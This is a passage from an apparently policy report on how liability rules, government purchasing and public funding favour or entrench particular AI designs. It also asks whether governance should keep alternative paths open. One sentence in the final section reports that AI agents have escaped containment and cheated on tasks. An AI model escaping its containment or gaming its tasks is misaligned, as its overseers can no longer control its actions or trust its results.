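| Negligence, weighing costs against benefits | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Strict liability | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Alternative-design test, if the court accepts the unusual design as an alternative | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
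| Alternative-design test, if it does not | $0 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Strict liability with a defence for undiscoverable flaws, if only the unusual design's flaws were undiscoverable | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| The same defence, if only the usual design's flaws were undiscoverable | $0 | $300,000 | −$300,000 |
| Safe harbour open to both designs | $0 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Safe harbour open only to the usual design | $0 | $300,000 | −$300,000 |

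Under strict liability, a company pays for injuries its product causes, however careful it was. A court doesn't need to ask whether the design was common. In this example, strict liability is the only rule under which the company's gain equals society's, because the company bears every cost. Real laws are rarely this simple, since the injured person usually has to prove that the product was defective.

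### When custom is the measure of care

Negligence law makes a company pay damages only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts often look at industry practice to decide what was reasonable. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that this taxes innovators and subsidises people who copy conventional technology. In their example, a doctor invents a way to stabilise the heads of car-crash victims that costs the same as the customary treatment but leaves 2% of patients with permanent spinal damage instead of 5%. Doctors who follow custom may win every lawsuit, while those who use the new method may have to compensate every patient left with spinal damage.

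Parchomovsky and Stein expect inventors to respond by making small improvements to accepted technology, or by keeping their inventions off the market. Rules of evidence make this worse, because some American states admit expert testimony only if it fits the scientific consensus, which can exclude the people who understand a new method. Some experimental evidence also supports a bias towards the familiar. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found in 1999 that judges preferred older products with known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average.

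Custom can deter makers from switching designs even if it doesn't decide every case. Suppose the maker of the unusual medical adviser lost half its cases. It would pay $100,000 in damages on top of its extra running cost, so switching would save money only if makers of the usual design lost more than 40% of their cases.

American courts are not supposed to treat custom as conclusive. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable after their barges sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. Only one tug line supplied radios at the time. In the excerpt that the economist Jim Whitney uses for teaching, Hand notes that a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable. He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Later courts have kept citing the passage, as the extracts in Go Syfert's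 *The Tj Hooper* (1932) show.

Hand's reasoning supports the view that liability rewards safer designs. Once a safer design is available at a reasonable price, companies that ignore it are negligent, and keeping the usual design becomes more expensive than switching. But a claimant has to prove that the alternative was available and would have helped. That was easy for a radio, and it would be much harder for an AI method that nobody has used outside a laboratory. Liability can therefore help a safer design spread once it is on the market, but it does less to help the first company that tries to sell it.

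Parchomovsky and Stein propose that courts either stop giving custom special weight and compare costs and benefits, or keep custom and give worthwhile innovations the same protection. They accept that custom makes verdicts more predictable and protects defendants from the whims of juries. Courts have little custom to consult on AI because the field is young, but technical standards and codes of practice could soon provide some. Custom could also discourage hospitals from buying an AI product, because courts hold doctors to customary care.

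### Proving that a safer design existed

Product liability law in many American states uses a more specific test. A person who claims that a product's design was defective must show that the maker could have used a reasonable, safer alternative design. If a court had a probability q of accepting the unusual medical adviser as such an alternative, the maker of the usual one would expect to pay $500,000 × q. Switching would save the maker money once q was above 20%.

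Henderson, a Cornell law professor who helped write the influential 1998 summary of these rules, argues in *Tort vs. Technology* (2016) that they favor new technology. Courts generally judge a product by the risks people could have known about when it was sold. A claimant may also find it harder to describe a better version of a new product than of one that has been studied and second-guessed for years.

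Courts also refuse to condemn a whole category of product. As Henderson explains, a claimant can argue that a bicycle would be more stable with longer handlebars, but not that it should have had three wheels, because that would make it a tricycle. Courts leave the choice between bicycles and tricycles to consumers and legislators. They make an exception for products that are very risky and of very little use, but few claims succeed under it.

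The rule that an alternative design must be a version of the same product protects an unfamiliar kind of AI from a court that dislikes it, but it gives the dominant approach the same protection. A claimant could argue that a chatbot should have had a better filter, or perhaps that a hybrid model would have been safer. But a court might well treat a planner with mathematical guarantees as a different product, in which case it would put no legal pressure on chatbot makers. The alternative-design test is therefore better at spreading improvements within an approach than at moving an industry to a new one.

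The test applies only if an AI system counts as a product. Henderson found in 2016 that American courts had refused to treat the information in software as a product, even when someone had suffered physical harm. They took a similar view of books. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not strictly liable to readers who relied on it and ate poisonous mushrooms. However, several courts treated aeronautical charts as products.

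A chatbot has features of both software and a book. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after a 14-year-old user killed himself. She allowed the claims only where they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never reached a jury. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products.

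If other courts follow Conway's distinction, companies will have a strong reason to improve age checks, warnings and controls. They will have less reason to change the network that produces the words, which is where most alternatives differ from the dominant approach.

### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853, 2024) covers software, including, according to its preamble, AI systems that people use through the cloud. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it will apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

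A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test does not directly mention industry custom, which helps unusual designs. But under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The maker of a medical adviser with the usual design would not lose a case just because a rival product injured fewer people, although a court could consider the rival among other factors.

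The rules on proof could favour systems that people can understand. A court must presume that a product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, or both, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. A manufacturer can rebut the presumption, which should be easier if its model is interpretable and it can show exactly why the model gave a particular answer. But novelty can also count against a company, since the preamble's other examples include an innovative medical device.

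Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This protects careful innovators, but in principle it could also reward opacity. If engineers could have found the flaws in a readable model but not those in an ordinary neural network, only the maker of the readable model would be liable.

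The EU has limited this danger in several ways. Courts must consider the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not just what the company knew. This includes knowledge that emerges after launch, for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example through software updates. Lawmakers also state in the preamble that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes, but it is unclear how courts will reconcile this with the defence. Individual countries may also keep or introduce rules that remove the defence for some products, so the same AI system could be treated differently across the EU.

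A large manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree not to pass the cost of claims on to that company. Such an agreement might make it easier for a start-up to sell a verified safety layer, although an injured person could still sue the start-up directly.

The law does not reward avoiding some of the harms that alternatives are meant to prevent, because discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability. An employer might choose a readable hiring model because it makes bias easier to find, but any legal incentive to do so would have to come from another law.

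Companies also have a defence if they have not yet put a product on the market or into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who should pay for harm during testing. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI under national negligence rules. Members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One Green member dismissed the worry about innovation, saying that we never call a phone charger innovative if it explodes in someone's house.

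### Safe harbours and private certifiers

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it follows an approved standard. In 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball proposed one for AI, in which the government would license private organisations to certify developers. Developers who opted in would get protection from many lawsuits. The original version of SB 813, a California bill from the same year, would have given certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill did not become law that year.

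Supporters of certification want to replace unpredictable verdicts with rules that experts can update quickly. Certainty matters most to a small company that one lawsuit could bankrupt, and a certifier might specialise in unusual designs. But full protection from liability removes the financial reason to be safer than the standard requires. Even if both versions of the medical adviser could get a certificate, the company would lose $100,000 by choosing the safer one.

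The effect depends on what the standard measures. If certifiers protected only systems that injured fewer than three patients in 10,000, the usual design would fail and the unusual one would pass. The company would then gain $400,000 by switching. Such a standard works only if someone can reliably measure the injury rate before release. If nobody can, certifiers will probably fall back on tests made for familiar designs.

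EU countries could not offer this kind of protection against claims for defective products, because the new directive forbids national laws that limit or exclude liability to the injured person. The United States has some similar protections. A manufacturer is generally protected from claims about a design that the federal government approved for its own use, if the manufacturer disclosed the dangers it knew about. Federal safety rules can also override state liability law.

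### Evidence from medical devices

The first large study of liability and innovation found that the two mostly rose together. Viscusi and the economist Michael Moore compared research spending with the cost of liability insurance at large American manufacturers in the mid-1980s. They estimated in 1993 that, at the average level of liability, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The effect turned negative only where liability was very high. But they were comparing different companies, and those that develop many new products may pay more for insurance.

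Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, had a better comparison, because American states changed their laws at different times. They counted patents from 1985 to 2005 by inventors living in states that capped damages for pain and suffering. Patenting of medical instruments was about 14% lower where damages were capped. The effect appeared mostly after five years and was strongest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not change.

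Their explanation is that doctors buy safer devices partly to avoid lawsuits. In their model, the value of a device to a doctor is

value = benefit to the patient − (risk of a bad outcome × expected cost of liability)

Suppose an old device has a benefit of 0.60 and a risk of 0.3, while a new one has a benefit of 0.55 and a risk of 0.1. If liability costs the doctor 0.5 per unit of risk, the old device is worth 0.45 to the doctor and the new one 0.50, so the doctor prefers the new one. If a cap reduces that cost to 0.2, the old device is worth 0.54 and the new one 0.53, so the doctor stays with the old one and the inventor loses a customer.

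The caps had no significant effect on the most valuable fifth of patents, measured by how often later patents cited them. The study is therefore good evidence that liability encourages useful safety improvements, but not that it produces breakthroughs.

The strongest evidence of harm from liability law comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Other suppliers faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants. Implants were a small part of these companies' business, and many stopped selling materials to any implant maker.

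*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It leaves out jaw and breast implants to measure the effect on products that had not caused the crisis. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices after 1990. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which had better access to other suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials, and not just weaker demand for implants, caused the decline. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall.

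In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later but did not rise above its normal level, which suggests that some inventions were lost rather than delayed. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit to patients from avoided implant failures.

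A third study, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020 to see what companies do while they are being sued. Major litigation lasted about seven years on average, during which defendants were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Lawyers often advise caution about redesigning a product during litigation, because a claimant may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Patenting did not slow, other product categories were unaffected, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. The devices that defendants introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones.

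The same study comes closest to testing a safe harbour. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law barred many state-law claims over medical devices approved under the strictest federal review. The number of lawsuits over those devices then fell. Such protection should bring new products to market sooner, but it may weaken the pressure that made later devices safer.

### What carries over to AI

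The implant crisis is probably the most relevant case for AI. A few companies supply general models and cloud computing to thousands of businesses, much as DuPont supplied polymers. If lawsuits over medical uses cost a model supplier more than it earned from those uses, it could refuse to serve medical start-ups, including those combining its model with an unusual safety system. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen, because the harms are hard to predict and small companies may go bankrupt before paying damages. A readable model that a hospital can run on its own computers would be less exposed to a supplier's withdrawal.

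The encouraging results from medical devices may not carry over as well to AI. A surgeon can compare two devices and may be sued for choosing the worse one, but many buyers of AI can do little to compare designs and bear little of the loss when something goes wrong. An injury is also easier to trace to a faulty hip joint than to one of many systems that influenced a decision. In their model of AI suppliers, Burnat and Davidson find that penalties tied directly to harm make a company safer even if it controls most of the evidence, but in practice a court needs enough evidence to establish what caused the harm.

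Liability deters least the disasters that most worry advocates of alternative designs. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company cannot pay more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $1 million. A design that halved the risk would save society $50 million a year but the company only $500,000. The largest AI companies have far more assets, so liability puts more pressure on them than on a small laboratory. But even they could not pay for the worst outcomes that Scientist AI and formal guarantees are meant to prevent.

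## Can government purchasing and funding entrench one design?

Government purchasing can entrench a design when the state is one of its first and largest customers. In commercial AI the state is neither, since the leading developers earn far more from companies and consumers. Governments still help the dominant approach somewhat by signing cheap deals that put language models in every agency and by funding computing centres built for very large training runs.

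### Demand, requirements and infrastructure

A guaranteed buyer lets manufacturers gain experience with a product that hardly anyone else would buy yet. The US Navy did this for light-water reactors, and the Pentagon and NASA did it for integrated circuits. According to the economist John Tilton, the US government bought the entire American output of these chips in 1962, at about $50 each. By 1968 the average price was $2.33 and the government's share had fallen to 37%.

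Arthur's model shows why the timing of government purchases matters. With Puffert's numbers, a technology wins once it leads by 21 adopters. If the first ten buyers are public agencies and all choose A, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 31/42, or about 74%. If the ten agencies instead wait until A leads by 40 and then all choose B, A still leads by 30 and wins.

Other buyers may also copy what the state asks for. In 1960 the US Department of Defense announced that it would generally buy or lease only computers that could run programs in COBOL, a new programming language. Manufacturers supplied COBOL to all their customers, and some banks still depend on it. The department later tried to do the same with another language, Ada, which it required for much of its own software until 1997. Ada never caught on widely in business. Its early tools were slow and expensive, and the department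 was by then a much smaller part of the computer market.

Public infrastructure makes some methods cheaper than others. A laboratory that gets free time on a supercomputer tends to choose methods that run well on it.

### The state is a small customer

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025). The department's announcement, however, gave $200 million as the ceiling for each company. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2.5% of the company's revenue at the time.

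The same contract would now be worth a much smaller share of Anthropic's revenue, about 0.15%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion.

The government also inadvertently tested its influence as a buyer early in 2026, when it ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces the order to a dispute over the Pentagon's reported demand to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz considered this growth disappointing, but a company that depended on the government could not have achieved it.

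Governments can hurt an AI company in other ways, such as by restricting its exports, but they do so more as regulators than as customers. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that official actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation.

Defence is the main exception, because the state is the only lawful buyer of many weapons. The Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 budget, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. If the Pentagon insisted on one way of controlling these vehicles, suppliers would have few other customers for a different design.

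### ChatGPT for a dollar

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole US government, made several deals with AI companies in 2025. Prices for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were as low as $0.47 to $1 per agency (FedScoop, August 2026). xAI then offered its Grok models for $0.42, and GSA (2025) described Grok as the final frontier model to join its collection.

With guaranteed demand, the government usually pays developers to learn how to make something, but in these deals the developers gave up revenue so that civil servants would learn to use their products.

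This makes it hard for a different kind of system to compete on price. Suppose a small company sells a readable tool for checking benefit claims at $5 per employee per month. An agency with 50,000 employees would pay $3 million a year for it, compared with $1 for a chatbot that does the job less well but also writes emails. The agency might still choose the tool, but someone would have to justify the expense.

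The discounts are now getting smaller. In September 2026 GSA announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI that charges agencies for what they use, at a 50% discount. GSA's current list has Claude at a 40% discount until January 2029, and state, local and tribal governments can use both offers. Sellers of unusual designs now have a real price to compete with, but many officials have had a year to build their work around chatbots.

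### What the buying rules ask for

The main American rules come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, told agencies that April to avoid costly dependence on a single supplier. Contracts must include protections, such as:

- help from the old supplier in transferring knowledge
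- data and models that an agency can move elsewhere
- rights to code and models produced under the contract
- clear licensing terms and prices

The April memo is fairly open to unusual designs. It defines AI broadly, encourages agencies to look for new entrants and strongly encourages them to specify results instead of methods. Agencies that run their own tests must use data the supplier cannot see. For example, a benefits office could ask for 98% accuracy and a reason for each decision, and a short list of readable rules might beat a language model. However, the memo does not cover national security systems, where the state has the most market power.

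In December the budget office added conditions on how models behave. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires language models to be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must request a document describing the model, which often includes its scores on language-model benchmarks. They can also ask for the model's system prompt and for tests that compare its answers to pairs of political questions. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) had added these conditions to its own purchasing guidance. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

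GSA then wrote a standard contract clause. The March 2026 draft covered all "AI capabilities" and banned foreign AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In June, GSA narrowed the clause to language models that process government data and replaced the ban with a preference for American models. The final version took effect on 19 October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the final clause also covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is an important feature.

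According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the final clause requires suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to keep answers factual and lets the government test a model or suspend its use at any time. Suppliers have seven days to report a change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate.

These conditions burden language models but not most alternatives. An additive model that predicts fraud doesn't answer questions, so it would not count as a language model. The same may be true of LawZero's Predictor, which returns a probability instead of text. Being exempt is a small advantage for these alternatives, as it is with compute thresholds. But a purchasing officer now has a ready-made contract for a chatbot and would have to write one for a planner with a verified safety layer.

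The clause could affect design indirectly through its rules on foreign control. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that large technology companies worried the draft might exclude open-source AI. The final clause relaxes these rules only for models that publish their training data and code as well as their weights. Several of the best-known hybrid models, including Qwen and Kimi, are Chinese and publish only their weights. American agencies can still buy hybrids from Nvidia or IBM, so the clause disadvantages some suppliers more than it disadvantages the hybrid design.

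There are early signs that other buyers are copying the clause. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private companies adopt the clause's structure, which gives buyers notice of a model change, access to the replacement and time to test it. That is one commentator's advice, and the terms would be useful for almost any AI product.

### Three suppliers of the same kind of model

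Protection against dependence on one supplier does little to protect technical variety. Economists often measure variety by the effective number of options,

N = 1 / Σᵢ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of spending that goes to option i. If an agency divides its budget equally among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, it has three effective suppliers. But all three sell large pretrained networks, so it has only one effective approach. If the agency moved 10% of the budget to a rule-based system and split the rest equally, it would have about 3.6 effective suppliers and 1.2 effective approaches.

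The protections may even strengthen the shared approach. A benefits office that moves from ChatGPT to Claude can keep most of its prompts, test questions and staff training. To move to an additive model, it would have to decide which facts about a claimant matter, collect thousands of past decisions and teach caseworkers to read the curves. A portability clause gets the office its data in a usable format, which helps in both cases, but its prompts, test questions and training are useful mainly with another language model.

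The April memo aims to keep prices down and prevent suppliers from locking in their customers, and competition among similar products achieves both. An agency that also wanted technical variety would have to ask for it separately.

### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's largest planned investment in AI is a set of up to seven computing centres called "gigafactories". On 30 July 2026 the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, invited bids to build them. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists minimum sizes of 75,000 advanced AI chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of three, or 600,000 altogether.

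DW reports an expected cost of €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. Open Future notes that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match, and that the rest of the public share depends on a budget governments have not yet agreed. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) shows that one group of bids was due on 3 December and the other is due on 4 February 2027, after an extension to let governments finish their budgets.

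EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the state as an "anchor customer" that promises to buy computing time, which makes it safer for private investors to build the gigafactories. Public money will not pay for the buildings directly. Eighteen countries have signed the purchasing agreement, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The arrangement is a traditional demand guarantee, but it covers computation rather than any particular model.

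If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a centre with 100,000 chips does about 4 × 10¹⁹.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10²¹ | 75 seconds |
| A model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold | 10²⁵ | 3 days |
| A model at the American states' threshold | 10²⁶ | 29 days |

A narrow tool or an additive model gains almost nothing from a machine this large. Programs that search for proofs or reason over explicit rules often gain little even from a small part of it, because they follow many different branches, while AI chips are best at doing the same multiplication on large blocks of numbers. Public money would then prolong what Hooker calls the "hardware lottery", in which research ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware.

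Other alternatives would benefit from the gigafactories because they are also neural networks that run well on these chips. They include LeCun's world models, text diffusion, Scientist AI and OpenAI's readable transformers. The readable transformers need too much computation for a commercial developer, but a public centre could give researchers three days to train one with 10²⁵ FLOP. The gigafactories therefore favour neural networks in general more than language models in particular.

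Much will depend on who gets the computing time. EuroHPC wants the centres to serve start-ups, smaller companies and researchers, but it also advertises them for training frontier models and running finished ones. A state that has promised to buy a great deal of computation will want it used, and language models can use any amount. Governments also find it hard to stop funding something they have already spent heavily on, as deLeon observed about reactors.

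### Public money for other approaches

Governments also fund alternatives directly, though on a much smaller scale. The largest recent commitment is the C$300 million that Canada and Germany have offered LawZero, which started in 2025 with about $30 million from philanthropists. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, led an earlier and larger American effort. In 2018 it promised more than $2 billion over several years for AI Next, a campaign to develop systems that could explain themselves and reason from context. The campaign produced useful research, but language models soon overtook it. The money was spread across many programmes, some on ordinary neural networks, so this is not a clean test of whether public funding can establish a rival design.

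China supports several routes to general AI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with state backing, works on systems that learn from little data and have built-in values. It presented a simulated child called Tong Tong in 2024. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (CSET, 2025) argues that Chinese scientists and officials take such alternatives more seriously than their Western counterparts do. Reliable budget figures are hard to find, and China's large technology companies put most of their AI money into language models. Still, work in China could keep some methods alive if Western funders dropped them, as it did for gene-edited crops.

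| Spending | Amount | Approximate US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | $80 million |
| LawZero, from Canada and Germany | up to C$300 million | $215 million |
| AMI Labs, from private investors | $1.03 billion | $1.03 billion |
| EU gigafactories, public and private | €30 billion | $34 billion |
| Anthropic's computing commitments | about $800 billion | $800 billion |

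Anthropic's spending commitments, which Mowshowitz takes from the company's stock-market filing, are about 2,700 times as large as the funding for ARIA's programme and LawZero combined. Including AMI Labs' funding reduces the ratio to about 600. Both ratios exaggerate the difference in research effort, because Anthropic will spend the money over many years and use much of the computation to serve customers.

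Nearly all of the larger sum in this ratio is private money that follows private revenue, and it would probably be there without any public contracts, so the ratio does not show that governments have foreclosed anything. It also does not show that the alternatives are short of funds for their current stage, because new ideas can be cheap to test. For example, the Google researchers who introduced the transformer trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

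The imbalance matters more once an idea has to be tested at scale. At DeepSeek's reported costs, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $17 million, so LawZero's public money would pay for about a dozen runs if it spent nothing on staff. That should be enough to test whether a Predictor works at a moderate size. It would not pay for the years of refinement that language models have had, and if the first large version did worse than a chatbot, it would be hard to tell whether the idea or the budget was the cause.

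## Should governance keep several paths open, or close some on purpose?

Keeping several approaches to AI open makes sense if society can notice mistakes in time and change course. If the first serious mistake could be irreversible, the case for closing a path before anyone takes it is stronger. By late 2026 the main proposals for closing paths were a ban on AI that is autonomous, general and highly intelligent all at once, a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pressure on developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. The ban and the speed limit would restrict what systems can do or how developers use them, while the pressure for readable reasoning could rule out particular designs.

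### Why keep options open?

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can change it fairly easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and industries depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Arthur's model of competing technologies gives one reason why. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem and recommended decisions that are easy to correct later, which often means keeping an alternative available.

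The dilemma only partly fits AI, because some harms are already visible. Agents have escaped their containment and cheated on tasks. But nobody knows whether such behaviour will get worse as models improve or whether developers will learn to prevent it, and a government would want to know that before narrowing its choices.

Economists can put a monetary value on this flexibility. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision to develop wild land. Development is permanent, but land left alone can still be developed later. If people will later learn more about what the land is worth, waiting has an extra benefit, which economists call option value. Option value disappears if no new information will arrive or if the decision is easy to reverse. A rule that forecloses a design resembles developing the land, because repealing the rule does not bring back the lost teams and skills.

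Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, also argues for variety, on grounds that do not depend on knowing the probabilities. In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (2007), he argues that variety protects against surprises nobody has thought of and reduces lock-in. But the options have to be substantially different. Suppose three companies each hold a third of the market with similar transformers, 0.1 apart on a scale of difference from 0 to 1. The Rao-Stirling measure of diversity gives 3 × ⅓ × ⅓ × 0.1, or about 0.03. If transformers held 90% of the market and a design at a distance of 0.9 held the rest, the score would be higher, at 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.08.

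Markets may not provide this variety on their own. In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011), Daron Acemoglu considers a leading technology that people want now and a lagging one that they may want later, for example because tastes change. If someone improves the lagging technology now, others may build on the improvement and replace it before people want it. Suppose an improvement would be worth 100 in ten years, but each year there is a 15% chance that somebody supersedes it. The inventor has a 0.85¹⁰ chance, about 20%, of still owning the best version by then, so the expected reward is about 20. Society gains more than that, because the later versions build on the first.

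Acemoglu thinks researchers with unusual beliefs or interests are a partial remedy, because they work on a lagging path even when it isn't profitable. Neural networks survived long neglect because researchers like these kept working on them. His argument is a good reason to fund alternatives to language models, but it does not show that regulators should exempt those alternatives from safety rules.

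### A spare path or a better leader?

Suppose the leading path is worth 100 but has a 30% chance of proving harmful and becoming worthless. Spending 10 now would keep open a second path that has a 50% chance of working and would be worth 80 if it did. Society would need the second path only if the first failed, so the expected value of keeping it open is 0.3 × 0.5 × 80 = 12, slightly more than it costs.

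| Situation | Expected value of the second path | Worth spending 10? |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 12 | Yes |
| The leader has only a 20% chance of proving harmful | 8 | No |
| The second path shares some of the leader's flaws and works a quarter of the time | 6 | No |
| Society would give up a harmful leader only half the time | 6 | No |

Society could instead spend the same 10 on trying to repair the leader if it proves harmful. An attempt that works with probability q is worth 0.3 × q × 100 = 30q, which is more than the second path's 12 when q is above 40%. Paying for both rarely makes sense in this example, because once society has paid for a repair, it needs the second path only if the repair fails. The second path is then worth 12 × (1 − q), which exceeds its cost of 10 only if q is below about 17%.

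For AI, repair means work on aligning, monitoring and interpreting language models. Nobody can estimate its chance of success well enough to say whether it is above or below 40%. But the example still shows that option value alone is not enough to justify variety, because the money could be spent on other things.

### Gans's case for doubling down

Gans (2024, revised 2025), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, makes the argument for repair formally. His model has two technologies, A and B, and two periods. Users differ in how well each technology suits them, and a fixed pool of scientists chooses which one to improve. Each success raises a technology's quality by one step. Either technology may be harmful, and people find out only by using it. Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of being harmful. If no harm appears after half of all users adopt it, that chance falls to about 18%,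 and if none appears after everyone adopts it, the chance falls to zero.

Suppose each step of quality is worth 100 and the harm subtracts 150. A has advanced one step and proved harmful, so using it loses 50. A second step would bring its net value to 50. B has not advanced, and one step would make it worth 100 minus the expected harm. If B has a 30% chance of being harmful, it is worth 100 − 45 = 55, and a planner acting for society would put most of the scientists on B. If the chance is 40%, B is worth only 40, and the planner would put most of them on A even though everyone knows A is harmful, which Gans calls doubling down.

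Gans agrees with Acemoglu that markets can produce too little variety, but for a different reason. He argues that without regulation, scientists ignore the harm and tend to crowd into the leading path, because each looks at the average reward there rather than at how little one more person adds.

Gans then ranks four policies for cases where A has proved harmful. The table uses his equations and the numbers above, assuming that B has a 30% chance of being harmful and that the chance of an advance is the square root of the share of scientists working on it.

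| Policy | Effect | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | People use A despite the harm, and most scientists try to improve it | 26.6 |
| Ban on research into A | Scientists move to B, but people keep using the harmful version of A | 1.9 |
| Ban on using A | Scientists and users all move to B | 27.5 |
| Tax on A equal to its harm | People use A only if it improves enough to cover the harm | 29.0 |
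| Liability for harm from A or B | Users of B also allow for the harm it might do | 30.2 |

Gans proves the order of the four policies for his model, though in some cases two of them tie. A research ban does worst because it leaves the harmful version in use and prevents anyone from improving it. The tax beats a ban on use because A can return to use once it is improved. Liability does best because it also covers suspected harm from B, while Gans assumes the government can tax only known harm. Having no rule does well with these numbers because A is very likely to improve enough to outweigh its harm.

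The ranking is a useful warning against stopping research while leaving the existing product on sale. It is less relevant to most proposals for closing off AI, which target systems not yet deployed.

### When users can't switch or harm can't be undone

Gans assumes that users and scientists can switch freely between technologies from one period to the next. He mentions light-water reactors and petrol cars as cases where switching away from the leading technology was costly, but his equations leave that cost out. The last row of the earlier table shows how much the switching cost matters, since the spare path there no longer covers its own cost.

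Lock-in strengthens the case for acting early, before people depend on the leading approach. It also strengthens the case for repairing that approach, since repair does not require anyone to switch.

The model also caps the harm at twice the value of one step of quality, so two steps of progress are enough to offset it. Gans accepts that if the harm is greater, using a technology known to be harmful is never worthwhile, and the case for banning its use or further research becomes stronger.

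Finally, the model assumes that everyone survives to the second period and can act on what the first one revealed. Suppose the leading path is worth 100 but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 20,000. The expected loss is 200, twice the benefit. A spare path helps prevent the disaster only if people use it instead of the leading one, or if tests reveal the danger first. Liability is also a weak deterrent to disasters this large.

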